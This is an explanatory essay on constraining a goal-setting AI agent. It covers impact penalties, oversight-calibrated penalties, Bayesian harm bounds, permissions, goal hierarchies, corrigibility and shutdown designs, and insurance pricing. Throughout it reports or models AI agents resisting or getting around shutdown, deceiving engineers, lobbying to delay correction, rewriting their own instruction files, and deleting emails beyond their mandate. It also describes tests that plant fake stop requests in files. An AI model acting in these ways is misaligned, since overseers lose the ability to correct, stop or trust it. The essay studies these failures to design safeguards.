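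With that correction and μ = 100, the agent could not raise the probability of any event that the facts describe by more than 1 percentage point. If the firm also knew that it could never lose more than $10 million, the agent would add at most $100,000 to the firm's expected loss. But this depends on the agent predicting its own impact correctly and on the chosen facts reflecting the harm. The firm would also have to establish the $10 million ceiling separately.

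Limiting an AI's effects also limits the useful ones, since a much cheaper battery would itself change the world. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making specific exceptions for the impact people want, which is easier than listing all the impacts they don't want.

### Gridworlds, sushi and off-switches

Researchers have tested simpler impact measures in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalise an agent for making situations harder to reach. Their measure, relative reachability, is

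*d* = (1/*N*) × Σ max(reach(baseline, *s*) − reach(now, *s*), 0),

where the sum runs over all *N* possible states *s* of the world. The "reach" function is 1 for the state the agent is already in, lower for a state that takes longer to reach, and 0 for one it can never reach. The baseline is the state used for comparison, such as the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing.

In one gridworld, a box blocks the way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck, while a slightly longer route pushes it to a recoverable position. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent could reach all ten states before moving the box. If pushing it into the corner left only four reachable, the penalty would be 0.6. If the longer route left nine, the penalty would be 0.1. In the experiment, agents with this penalty took the longer route. A cruder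 penalty, based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, was the same for both routes, and the agent pushed the box into the corner.

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, measures the agent's ability to achieve other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary rewards, which can be random. For each one, *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the agent could expect if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that reward as well as possible. The penalty compares this with doing nothing, written ∅:

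penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|.

The agent then maximises its main reward minus λ × penalty/scale, where λ sets the strength of the penalty and the scale is usually the sum of the *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅). Suppose the agent could earn 4, 6 and 10 on three auxiliary goals by doing nothing, and an action would change these to 4, 5 and 13. The penalty is 0 + 1 + 3 = 4. Dividing by the scale of 20 gives 0.2, so with λ = 0.67 the penalty reduces the agent's reward for the action by about 0.13.

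Attainable utility preservation penalizes gains as well as losses in an agent's ability to earn auxiliary rewards, because an agent that becomes able to do much more is also harder to control. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, treats both this measure and relative reachability as weighted sums of changes in value, but relative reachability normally counts only reductions. In one gridworld, the agent would be shut down before reaching its goal unless it disabled an off-switch. The agent with relative reachability disabled the switch, because staying on doesn't reduce what an agent can reach. The agent with attainable utility preservation left the switch alone, because shutdown would have ended its ability to earn any auxiliary reward, so avoiding it counted as a large change.

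That agent had a perfect model of its world and looked nine steps ahead. A version that learned from experience and compared only the next step disabled the switch at the usual settings.

A lot depends on the baseline:

| Compared with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The starting state | The agent takes sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it |
| A world where the agent never acted | The agent earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt, then puts it back so that it breaks |
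| Doing nothing at the last step only | The agent may miss delayed effects unless it also predicts what happens later |

Saving the vase and then breaking it is called offsetting. The agent breaks the vase after collecting its reward because this returns the world to how it would have been without the agent. The last baseline in the table removes this incentive, but "doing nothing" isn't always harmless. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a car on a winding road crashes if the driver does nothing, so spilling coffee over the seats adds no penalty.

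An agent might also avoid the penalty by building a helper. Attainable utility preservation measures what the agent itself could achieve. If the agent creates a powerful program that pursues the agent's main goal and keeps the agent's own abilities as they would have been, the penalty could stay near zero while the helper makes large changes to the world. Extending the measure to cover helpers would mean deciding which programs count as part of the agent.

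An agent that sets its own objective could also weaken the impact penalty without changing it. Turner and colleagues show that if a designer multiplies the main reward by some number, the penalty weight λ has to rise by the same factor to keep the agent's behaviour the same. If an agent adopted a new objective with rewards 100 times as large and λ stayed fixed, the penalty would therefore carry 100 times less weight relative to the reward. Armstrong and Levinstein's maximum for *u* prevents this, but only if the agent cannot change the maximum.

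Neither measure needs a definition of harm, which is convenient but means that an action with a small penalty can still cause a large loss. For example, sending one email could give away all of the firm's trade secrets while barely changing which states are reachable in a gridworld-like model of the office.

### A penalty that adjusts after each failure

Designers of these penalties have to guess how strong to make them. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, describe a system that adjusts the strength as it goes. Several overseers, which can be weaker AI models, score each proposed action and a cautious default action. The penalty is the total difference between the two sets of scores, and the agent takes the action with the highest value of its own utility minus λ × penalty. After each action, the system updates λ:

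new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α).

The loss is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if it wasn't, α is the rate of harm the firm will tolerate, and η sets the size of each adjustment. With α = 0.05, one harmful action raises λ by as much as 19 safe actions lower it.

The guarantee follows from adding up these updates. After *T* actions, λ has changed by η × (number of harmful actions − α*T*). But λ cannot rise much above the level λ\* at which the agent always takes the default, because the default is harmless by assumption. If λ starts at λ₀, the number of harmful actions is therefore at most

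α*T* + (λ\* − λ₀)/η + 1.

If λ\* = 3, λ₀ = 0 and η = 0.3, the limit for 1,000 actions is 50 + 10 + 1 = 61. The limit holds even if someone chooses every situation to make the system fail, so it doesn't depend on what the agent wants.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three solutions to each problem. About half the time, it had instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough solution. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed the solutions.

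| Rule for choosing a solution | Chosen solutions with a hidden flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most basic one | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% harmful | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 25% harmful | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough one | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The system stayed close to its targets, but at the 5 percent target it lost most of the benefit of the better agent. It lost much less in a text adventure game. With a target of 15 percent, ethical violations fell from 21.5 to 12.7 percent and the reward stayed about the same.

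Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method controls a long-run rate and is less suitable for very rare catastrophes. This is a serious limitation for the battery agent, because the firm could not tolerate even one ruined codebase, let alone 61. The system also learns from harm that has already happened, so someone has to recognise each harmful action and report it. If every overseer gives a harmful action the same score as the default, its penalty is zero, and no value of λ will stop the agent from taking it.

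### Believing the worst plausible theory

Ideally, the firm would block a harmful action before the agent took it. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) work out how to limit the probability of harm when nobody knows which theory of the world is correct. They compare the problem to consulting a committee of wise people, one of whom is right. If even the most pessimistic member thinks an action is safe enough, then it is, because the member who is right can't be more pessimistic than that.

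Not every theory is equally plausible, so they use Bayesian probabilities. Each theory starts with a prior probability, and data raises or lowers it to give a posterior probability. Suppose the battery agent wants to send design files to an outside laboratory, and there are four theories about what would happen:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance of harm if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
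| The laboratory is secure | 60% | 0.1% |
| The laboratory is slightly careless | 30% | 0.5% |
| The laboratory shares files with partners | 9% | 4% |
| A competitor controls the laboratory | 1% | 50% |

The average chance of harm, weighted by the posterior probabilities, is about 1.1 percent. That would be a serious underestimate if a competitor controlled the laboratory.

Bengio and colleagues instead discard the least plausible theories and use the highest chance of harm among the rest as the limit. A theory stays if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and every more probable theory (this α is unrelated to the tolerated rate of harm above). With α = 0.05, the first three theories stay and the limit is 4 percent. With α = 0.004, all four stay and the limit is 50 percent.

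The guarantee works because data rarely makes the true theory look very implausible. The chance that its posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. If the true theory has a prior of 0.1, there is at most a 5 percent chance that its posterior will ever fall below 0.005. A cutoff of 0.004 therefore gives at least a 95 percent chance that the true theory stays on the list. While it is there, the highest prediction on the list cannot be lower than the true chance of harm. With the less cautious cutoff of 0.05, the same argument guarantees only a 50 percent chance that the true theory stays on the list.

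This approach can work without knowing the agent's goal. Sending files to a competitor does the same damage whether the agent wants money or scientific fame, so a theory only has to predict the action's consequences correctly. The approach is harder to apply when the harm depends on what the agent does next. If the agent asks for access to the customer database, the danger depends on its plans, and a theory that leaves out its real goal may predict no harm.

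The guarantee also requires that the list include the true theory, or an equivalent one, with positive prior probability. Unawareness is therefore still a problem, though it now concerns consequences more than goals.

Bengio and colleagues' approach requires harm to be a yes-or-no event, and it leaves others to define that event and produce data about it. Limiting the probability of the event does not limit how severe it is. The risk also adds up over many actions, as a gate's errors do over many changes. If each of 25 actions has a 10 percent chance of disaster, the overall chance is about 93 percent.

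An agent might also tamper with the record of harm. As long as the record is accurate, a theory that predicts actual harm and a theory that predicts recorded harm fit the data equally well, so both can stay on the list. If tampering itself counts as harm under the first theory, the system can reject the first attempt to tamper, before the record becomes unreliable.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated slot machine with ten levers, which exploded if a reward was too high. A low α made the system reject almost every lever, so it rarely exploded and earned little. A high α allowed frequent explosions. Values in between did about as well as averaging over all the theories, so the experiment doesn't show a practical advantage for the cautious rule. Calculating these probabilities for anything as complicated as a real firm is an open problem, as is stopping an agent from finding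 actions that the risk estimator wrongly rates as safe.

### A scientist without goals

The same line of research led Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) to a broader proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They want developers to build "Scientist AI", a system that explains the world and answers questions but doesn't pursue goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use them to estimate the probability of an answer. People could use the system for research, or as a guardrail that blocks an agent's proposed action if it estimates that the risk of harm is too high.

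A system that only makes predictions can still influence events. A forecast that a candidate will win an election may help the candidate win, and a system rewarded for accurate forecasts could learn to exploit this. Under the 2025 proposal, the system would predict what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no effect. Its training would also not depend on what its answers cause in the real world.

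Bengio and colleagues expect such a system to become safer with more computing power, because its training has a single best solution that more computing helps it approach. But the system is a proposal, and their argument is about a well-trained version. A partly trained one could still be wrong about the cases that matter most.

If a Scientist AI worked, it would have no final goal that could change. But the firm wants an agent that gets things done. The firm could ask the Scientist AI which experiment is most likely to lead to a cheaper battery, run that experiment automatically, and ask again. The combined system would then be pursuing a goal, even though the Scientist AI itself would not. If the Scientist AI were used as a guardrail, someone would also have to decide what counts as harm and how much risk is acceptable. The paper concedes that it seems impossible to define unethical behaviour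 formally without listing every case.

### Budgets, deadlines and permissions

The firm could also limit what the agent has to work with. Bengio and colleagues mention narrowing an AI system's knowledge to one field, restricting the actions it can take, and making it plan only a short way ahead. The firm can also set a spending limit and an end date for the agent.

A spending cap enforced by the account limits what an agent can spend, whatever its goal, but it doesn't limit the damage the agent can do. An agent with only $1,000 to spend could email the firm's trade secrets to a competitor for almost nothing, which could cost the firm $5 million.

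Capping an agent's resources caps the harm it can do only if the harm from each unit of the resource has a known limit. Suppose the battery agent starts trading electricity with $10,000. If it can only buy electricity that it pays for in advance, its trading losses cannot exceed $10,000. If it can also promise to deliver electricity later at a fixed price, its losses have no limit even though its budget is the same, because it may have to buy that electricity after the market price has risen to fifty times what it expected.

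Time limits have a similar gap, because the effects of an action can outlast the agent. An agent that runs for one hour can publish a dangerous file that stays online for years, or start a helper program on someone else's computer. Limits on how far ahead an agent plans may still be useful. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites 2025 work by Farquhar and colleagues in which language-model agents avoided some multi-step ways of cheating when they optimised only for the short term, with an overseer's approval standing in for later results. Limiting planning in this way makes elaborate schemes less likely, but an agent can still do a lot of harm in one step.

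Permissions come closest to a real bound on harm. If an agent can change only a copy of the codebase, and the firm keeps the original out of its reach, the most the firm can lose if the agent destroys code is the work in the copy and the cost of replacing it. This bound depends on the restriction working in practice, and in the summer of 2026 agents escaped from test environments that their developers thought were sealed. The restriction also has to cover people, because an engineer who copies the agent's code into the original without checking it lets the agent change the original indirectly.

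Permissions have one big advantage over predictions about goals. A computer can refuse every action that isn't on a short list, so the firm only has to examine the actions it allows. For each one, it can consider how much damage a hostile agent could do with it, alone or together with the others. The firm can estimate the cost of restoring a copy of the codebase, but not the cost of publishing a battery design, because it cannot know what every reader will do with the design. Forbidding the agent to show anyone a design would avoid that problem, but the agent would then not be much use.

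## Limiting which goals it may adopt

Quantilizers, penalties and permissions limit what the agent can do but let it adopt any goal. The firm could also restrict the agent's goals by fixing the most important ones and letting the agent revise the rest, building the agent to accept correction, having it learn its goals from people, or giving it written rules. Any of these methods could also rule out profitable goals, so the firm has to ask how much benefit it would give up with each.

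### Fixed goals at the top

Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, proposes that a self-improving agent should work under a stack of five goals. For the battery agent, they might look like this:

| Layer | Example |
|---|---|
| Safety constitution | Never alter customer records |
| Founding mission | Find cheaper ways to store electricity |
| Owner's goal | Cut the cost of the firm's home battery by a fifth |
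| Improvement objective | Get better at simulating electrolytes |
| Current task | Run tonight's simulations |

A lower goal may narrow a higher one but never override it. If the owner hasn't set a new goal, the agent may derive one from its own experience. It can adopt that goal without asking if it stays within the higher goals, needs no new permissions, has a measurable test of success and a limit on time or money, and is reversible. The owner must approve any change to the founding mission, the privacy policy, the intended users, the ceiling on the agent's autonomy or its effects on the outside world. An idle agent may only do things like tidying its memory, testing itself and retrying failed tasks.

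Yang would also keep the permissions, tests, logs and shutdown control on a separate system that the agent cannot edit. *Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) describes a reported case that shows the need for this separation. An agent running on OpenClaw, a popular agent program, scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing its own behaviour. Nobody noticed the resulting change in behaviour for two weeks.

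Nobody has yet shown that Yang's design works. The hardest part is deciding what the upper goals mean. Software can easily check whether a new goal needs another permission or has a deadline, but it is much harder to tell whether trading electricity falls under "find cheaper ways to store electricity". The agent could plausibly argue that it does, since a trader who buys power at night and sells it by day does part of a battery's job. If the agent settles the question, it is deciding whether its own goal is allowed. A second AI model might misread the upper goal in the same way, and settling every doubtful case would take up much of the owner's time. "Reversible" is no easier to interpret, since the firm can take a battery design off its website but can't delete the copies its competitors have saved.

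The stack doesn't have to cost the firm much. If the agent found an opportunity worth $5 million a year outside its mission, it could still ask the firm for permission to pursue it. The firm would lose that money only if it failed to recognise a good opportunity or took too long to approve it.

### Building an agent that accepts correction

The firm will probably make mistakes in the upper layers and want to fix them later. An agent that judges the future by its present goal has a reason to resist. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied the simplest kind of correction, a button that shuts the agent down. They wanted an agent that would:

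1. shut down when someone presses the button;
2. not try to prevent the press;
3. not try to cause the press;
4. build other agents only if they obey the button too;
5. otherwise pursue its normal goal.

An obvious approach is to score the agent on its normal goal until someone presses the button, and on shutting down after that. But it is hard to choose how many points shutting down should earn. Suppose the battery agent expects 10 points from normal work, and there is a 50 percent chance that the engineers will press the button. The agent could give up 1 point of normal work to hide a fault from them, which lowers that chance to 10 percent, or to alarm them, which raises it to 90 percent.

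| Points for shutting down | Leave the engineers alone | Hide the fault | Alarm the engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The agent deceives the engineers if shutdown is worth too little and provokes them into shutting it down if shutdown is worth too much. It does neither when shutdown is worth 10 points, but if it makes a discovery that raises the value of its normal work to 50 points, it again has a reason to hide the fault.

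Stuart Armstrong's utility indifference technique adjusts the balance automatically by adding a correction to the shutdown score, so that the agent always expects the same total whether or not someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that their version of this agent won't give up any of its normal score just to change the chance of a press.

Unfortunately, it won't give up anything to keep the button working either. If the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery and a stop command would take an extra minute to write, it will leave the command out. The agent may also use the button to avoid bad luck. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches the coin, it expects 5 points on average. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The agent values each plan as if the button will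 stay unpressed, which under this plan happens only when the coin lands heads, so it values the plan at 10 points. Such an agent might take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown whenever it lost.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) presents a design that meets all five requirements. Holtman first simulates an agent without this design. The agent runs a car factory for 25 steps, and in each step it can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. A petrol car earns 2 points until people press a button to end petrol production, and loses 2 points after that. An electric car always earns 1 point. People will press the button after six steps, but the agent can build one fewer car in a step and lobby them to wait.

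When lobbying had no effect, the agent built petrol cars for six steps and then switched to electric. When lobbying had any effect, the agent used it to delay the press, and with enough influence it put the press off for the factory's whole life. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, putting off the press for all 25 steps earns 500 points from petrol cars, compared with 310 for six steps of petrol cars and 19 of electric ones. In one setting, Holtman removed the incentive to lobby by raising the reward for electric cars after the press to exactly 2 points. At 2.5 points, the agent lobbied for an earlier press.

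Holtman's solution is a safety layer that makes the agent calculate the right balance itself when someone presses the button. Holtman proves that the layer works in a large class of worlds and that it gives the agent a reason to protect the layer's key parts. The proof excludes "hostile" worlds, where something may be strong enough to break the layer. Holtman also mentions a later paper's example of an agent that meets all the requirements but is still less correctable than people would like. For the battery agent, the layer would have to apply to every goal it adopts, including those nobody listed.

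### Ranking obedience above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the agent five separate scores instead of one. They cover deferring to people, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The agent maximises

*U* = α₁*U*₁ + α₂*U*₂ + α₃*U*₃ + α₄*U*₄ + α₅*U*₅,

where the weights get smaller from α₁ to α₅. The task score has a fixed maximum size, and the gaps between the weights are large enough that success at the task never makes up for a lie or for acting without approval. This suits an agent that sets its own objectives, because a new objective would replace only the fifth score. As long as the new score stays within the same limits, the other four still take priority.

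Nayebi proves that, in the version with a single decision, the best policy is always to wait for a person's approval. Waiting could take a lot of time. If an engineer needs five minutes to check each action, checking 1,000 actions will take about 83 hours.

Nayebi also covers agents that act over many steps and have learned the five scores imperfectly. The chance that such an agent ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible is at most

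*k* × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹),

where *k* is the limit for one step, *T* is the number of steps and γ is the discount factor.

This guarantee is much weaker than it looks, because the theorem covers only agents with γ below 1/9, which value the next step at less than about 11 percent of the current one. The theorem requires a safety margin for each protected score, and each margin must be larger than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by the maximum task score. The margin for avoiding irreversible effects can't be more than α₄, while the sum is more than 4α₄ because it includes α₄ and three larger weights. So 8γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1, which requires γ to be less than 1/9. With γ = 0.1 and a limit of 0.1 percent for one step, the limit is 1.1 percent for two steps and 11.1 percent for three. For four steps it is more than 100 percent, which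 is useless to the firm. A battery agent that has to plan for a year needs a guarantee that lasts much longer.

### Indifference to its own lifespan

The philosopher Elliott Thornley instead proposes training agents to have no preference between a shorter run and a longer one, whatever their other goals. Such an agent would have no reason to resist shutdown in order to get more done, even if its goal was to make paperclips. Cullen and colleagues have trained simple agents to behave this way in gridworlds.

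Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that this indifference greatly reduces an agent's performance. In one gridworld, the agent can collect coins for two steps, or press a button that gives it three more steps. An agent trained to be indifferent picks each length about half the time, however many coins the longer run offers. If the short run yields 1 coin and the long one yields 99, an ordinary agent will collect 99 coins and the indifferent one will average 50. Thorstad calls this kind of loss a "safety tax". The battery firm could avoid much of it by deciding how long each project runs, since the loss occurs only when the agent controls the length.

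Thorstad also doubts that anyone has shown the shutdown problem to be hard enough to justify such a tax. An agent could prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, just as a dog may want to eat something disgusting it found on a walk but still drop it when its owner says so. The request is also evidence that something is wrong, because people who urgently want to stop an agent have probably noticed a problem. This argument is persuasive for an agent that cares what people want, but less reassuring for one that may have replaced that concern with a goal of its own.

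### Learning the goal from people

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed building machines that pursue what people want but are uncertain what that is. They would learn this from people's choices, and the uncertainty would give the machines a reason to accept correction.

Suppose the battery agent has a plan that will earn the firm $1 million if the plan is what the firm wants, and lose it $1 million if not. The agent thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the firm wants it. Going ahead without asking is worth $200,000 on average. If the agent first asks an engineer who always judges correctly, the plan goes ahead only if the firm wants it, so asking is worth $600,000 on average. The agent therefore prefers to let the engineer stop it.

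Real engineers make mistakes. If the engineer is wrong with probability *e*, asking is worth $(0.6 − *e*) million, so the agent should ask as long as *e* is below 40 percent. If the agent watches the firm for a year and becomes 99 percent sure, going ahead is worth $980,000 and asking is worth $(0.99 − *e*) million, so it will stop asking if the engineer is wrong more than 1 percent of the time. This is efficient if the agent's confidence is justified, but if it has learned the wrong thing, it will no longer consult the person who could have corrected it.

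Another problem is that the agent may be uncertain only about how to achieve its goal, and not about the goal itself. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that must maximise people's "internal satisfaction" and is unsure what satisfies them. It would accept information about whether people prefer opiates or stimulants. But it would resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people, because it is certain that satisfaction is the goal.

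Holtman also points out that an agent that accepts amendments to its instructions has a reason to talk people into amendments that make its goal easier to achieve. The most dangerous amendments make the agent less willing to accept further ones. For example, the battery agent might ask to skip approval for "routine" decisions. An engineer tired of approving them might agree, and the agent could then treat later objections as routine too.

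In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that an AI system work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had developed further together. The system would act where those wishes agreed, rather than on what people happen to want now. In principle this gives up very little value, because people would get whatever they would want after thinking it through.

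Nobody knows how to build it, though, and people's extrapolated wishes might still disagree. The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes a description of the task as "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless" for ordinary programming, and reports that Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as it was published. Even someone who trusted the process completely would not know what the AI was going to do, because, as Yudkowsky explained in a mailing-list post, humanity's extrapolated wishes might include changing the process itself or replacing the AI with another program.

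### Written rules and whether models follow them

Developers also write down how their models should behave. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to stay within an agreed scope of autonomy when they work on their own, and not to adopt extra goals, such as avoiding shutdown or gathering resources, as ends in themselves. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude asks the model not to undermine people's ability to correct, retrain or shut it down, though it may object openly and decline to help with something it thinks is wrong. Microsoft published a draft code for its models in September 2026.

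These rules keep most of the benefit, since a model can still choose its own subgoals. Sheth and colleagues think that such rules can prevent some kinds of failure but can't cover every unsafe action. A rule can also drop out of a model's working memory. They describe a user who told an OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting on an email inbox. When the agent's working memory filled up, the software that condensed it dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting emails while the user was unable to stop it remotely.

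Shutdown tests give some idea of how well models follow one such rule. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. When the prompt told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. In a follow-up by Google DeepMind researchers, three leading models stopped resisting completely once the instructions explained how to comply.

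Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested seven newer models on a wider range of tasks and shutdown requests. They took records of agents at work, inserted a request to stop, and looked at what each model did next. In the main test, the model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its authorised operator. In another test, it had no way to check. The researchers also hid fake stop requests in files and query results that the agents read, to see whether an outsider could halt their work. The results for Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, were:

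| Model | Did not stop, signature available | Did not stop, no signature | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

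Without signatures, Gemini 3.1 Pro usually stopped when it should have, but it also stopped for most of the fake requests, so anyone who could put text in front of it could interrupt its work. Fable 5 ignored nearly all the fake requests, but also almost a quarter of the real ones when it couldn't check them. When a signature was available, it stopped every time on these tasks. Signatures therefore look like an easy improvement, since they let an agent obey its owner without obeying everyone else.

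They didn't solve the problem completely. In recorded sessions with real software developers, 61 percent of the responses that failed to comply came after the model confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models put the task first or kept going to finish work that was nearly done. When a request to stop mentioned that the budget was running out, Kimi K3 treated this as a reason to hurry and apply its fix.

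Biyani and colleagues did not test the models against any developer's published rules, and stopping on request is only a small part of those rules. Their results don't show whether a model will adopt a forbidden goal. Even an agent that ignores only 0.3 percent of genuine stop requests has about a 78 percent chance of ignoring at least one of 500 requests, if the failures are independent.

### Open-ended systems

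Restrictions on goals cost the most when the point of a system is to find things that nobody thought to ask for. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended if it keeps producing things that are both novel and learnable to an observer. Write ℓ(*t*, *T*) for the observer's average error in predicting item *T* after seeing the first *t* items. The two conditions are:

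- **Novelty.** For any *t* and any later item *T*, there is an even later item *T*′ with ℓ(*t*, *T*′) > ℓ(*t*, *T*).
- **Learnability.** If *t* < *t*′ < *T*, then ℓ(*t*′, *T*) < ℓ(*t*, *T*).

In other words, someone who stops watching today will always face something harder to predict later, but would get better at predicting by continuing to watch. A television that shows random static fails the novelty condition, because the viewer soon learns all there is to learn about it. One that keeps switching to unrelated channels isn't learnable. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, meets both conditions. As it trained, it kept finding strategies that surprised experts, who improved by studying them.

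Hughes and colleagues argue that any AI system with broadly superhuman abilities must be open-ended, because it has to discover things that aren't in the human data it learned from. They compare this to science, where people form hypotheses and test them. They also describe POET, a system that evolves obstacle courses alongside the agents that run them. By moving agents between courses, POET produced agents that could handle courses too hard to learn by direct training. If research works like this, a firm that allows only goals with an obvious link to batteries may rule out the indirect goals that lead to the best battery.

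Approving every step by hand could be just as burdensome. Sheth and colleagues note that FunSearch, a system that evolves programs, needed about a million attempts to find a useful new method for packing items into bins. Checking them all at one a minute, day and night, would take a person nearly two years.

Even so, Sheth and colleagues argue that safety has to come before deployment. They define open-endedness in almost the same way and point out that it makes one-off approval unreliable, because later outputs may be nothing like the ones people tested. They also think speed, novelty and safety trade off against each other, so no system can maximize all three.

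The definition supports only part of this. It implies that today's observer will find some future outputs hard to predict, but not that those outputs will be harmful. AlphaGo, like a chess program, could keep surprising people forever without hurting anyone. Sheth and colleagues accept that novelty and learnability alone don't imply misalignment. Learnability even helps, since people who keep watching an open-ended system should get better at predicting it, but the danger is that they will learn partly from accidents.

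The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Hughes and colleagues want safety and open-endedness to develop together, and say nobody should build an open-ended system that people can't understand or direct. Sheth and colleagues don't want broad limits on research, and would allow much freer exploration in art and games than in science or robotics. They differ mainly on timing. Hughes and colleagues expect the right safety methods to depend on how the system works, which makes it hard to finish the safety research first. Developers could respect both concerns by building open-ended systems in isolation and deploying them later, if the isolation holds.

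Delaying the agent by a year would also cost the battery firm the $400,000 surplus it expected. If the extra research halved the 1 percent annual chance of a $10 million loss, it would save $50,000 a year on average, and the firm would need eight years to make up for the delay. The case for waiting is much stronger if the research also prevents losses from goals that nobody has listed, but the firm has no estimate of those losses.

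## What it takes to put a price on such a system

If the firm cannot estimate its losses from goals that nobody has listed, it might pay an insurer to cover those losses. The insurer would need its own estimate, or a contract that works without one.

### How an insurer sets a premium

An insurer starts with the expected loss, which is frequency times severity and comes to $100,000 a year for the battery firm. It then adds a margin for running costs and profit, and a charge for the capital it holds in reserve, because the investors who supply that capital expect a return.

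Xu and colleagues write the premium as

*P* = (1 + θ) × E[*L*] + λ × CVaR₉₅(*L*).

Here *L* is the loss the insurer pays, θ is the ordinary margin and λ sets the charge for capital. CVaR₉₅, or conditional value at risk, is the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases. The worst five years in a hundred would include one $10 million loss and four years with no loss, so their average loss is $2 million. With θ = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, the premium is $120,000 + $200,000 = $320,000. The firm would keep $180,000 of its $500,000 benefit and would be insured against the loss.

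With λ = 0.3, one of the values Xu and colleagues test, the premium rises to $720,000, which is more than the agent earns. So a risk can be too expensive to insure even when its odds are known perfectly. An insurer with many independent policies needs less capital per policy and can charge less, which is why independence matters so much below.

### When the odds are only a range

Suppose everyone agrees that the loss would be $10 million, but knows only that its yearly chance is between 0.1 and 5 percent.

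| Yearly chance of loss | Expected loss | Surplus without insurance | Premium (θ = 0.2, λ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $490,000 | $32,000 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $400,000 | $320,000 |
| 5% | $500,000 | $0 | $1,600,000 |

This is less of a problem for the firm than for the insurer. If the firm could survive losing $10 million, it can run the agent knowing that it will at least break even on average. The insurer has to name one premium, and $320,000 would not cover its losses if the true chance of a claim were 5 percent. If it charges $1.6 million, the only buyers will be firms that have reason to think their own agents are unusually dangerous, a problem insurers call adverse selection.

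Operating experience narrows the range of plausible loss probabilities slowly. Ruling out a 5 percent annual chance of loss with 95 percent confidence takes 59 years of operation without a loss, and ruling out anything above 0.1 percent takes about 3,000. Three thousand firms could collect that evidence in one year, but only if their agents were comparable. If an agent takes up a new goal, its own earlier record may no longer apply.

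The table also assumes that no loss can exceed $10 million. Suppose that a loss ten times as large is always a tenth as likely, so there is a 0.1 percent chance of losing $100 million, a 0.01 percent chance of losing $1 billion, and so on. Each step adds another $100,000 to the expected loss. If the list stops at $10 trillion, the expected loss is $700,000 and the firm should switch the agent off. If the list never stops, the expected loss is infinite. The firm could not tell these cases apart from its own records, because all losses above $10 million combined would happen about once in 900 years. Without a cap on losses, then, the firm can conclude nothing definite about its surplus from the range of odds for the $10 million loss.

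### A capped payout is not capped harm

An insurer can avoid this problem by limiting what it pays, though the policy does not reduce the harm. With a limit of $2 million and the same range of odds, its expected payout is between $2,000 and $100,000 a year, however large the loss.

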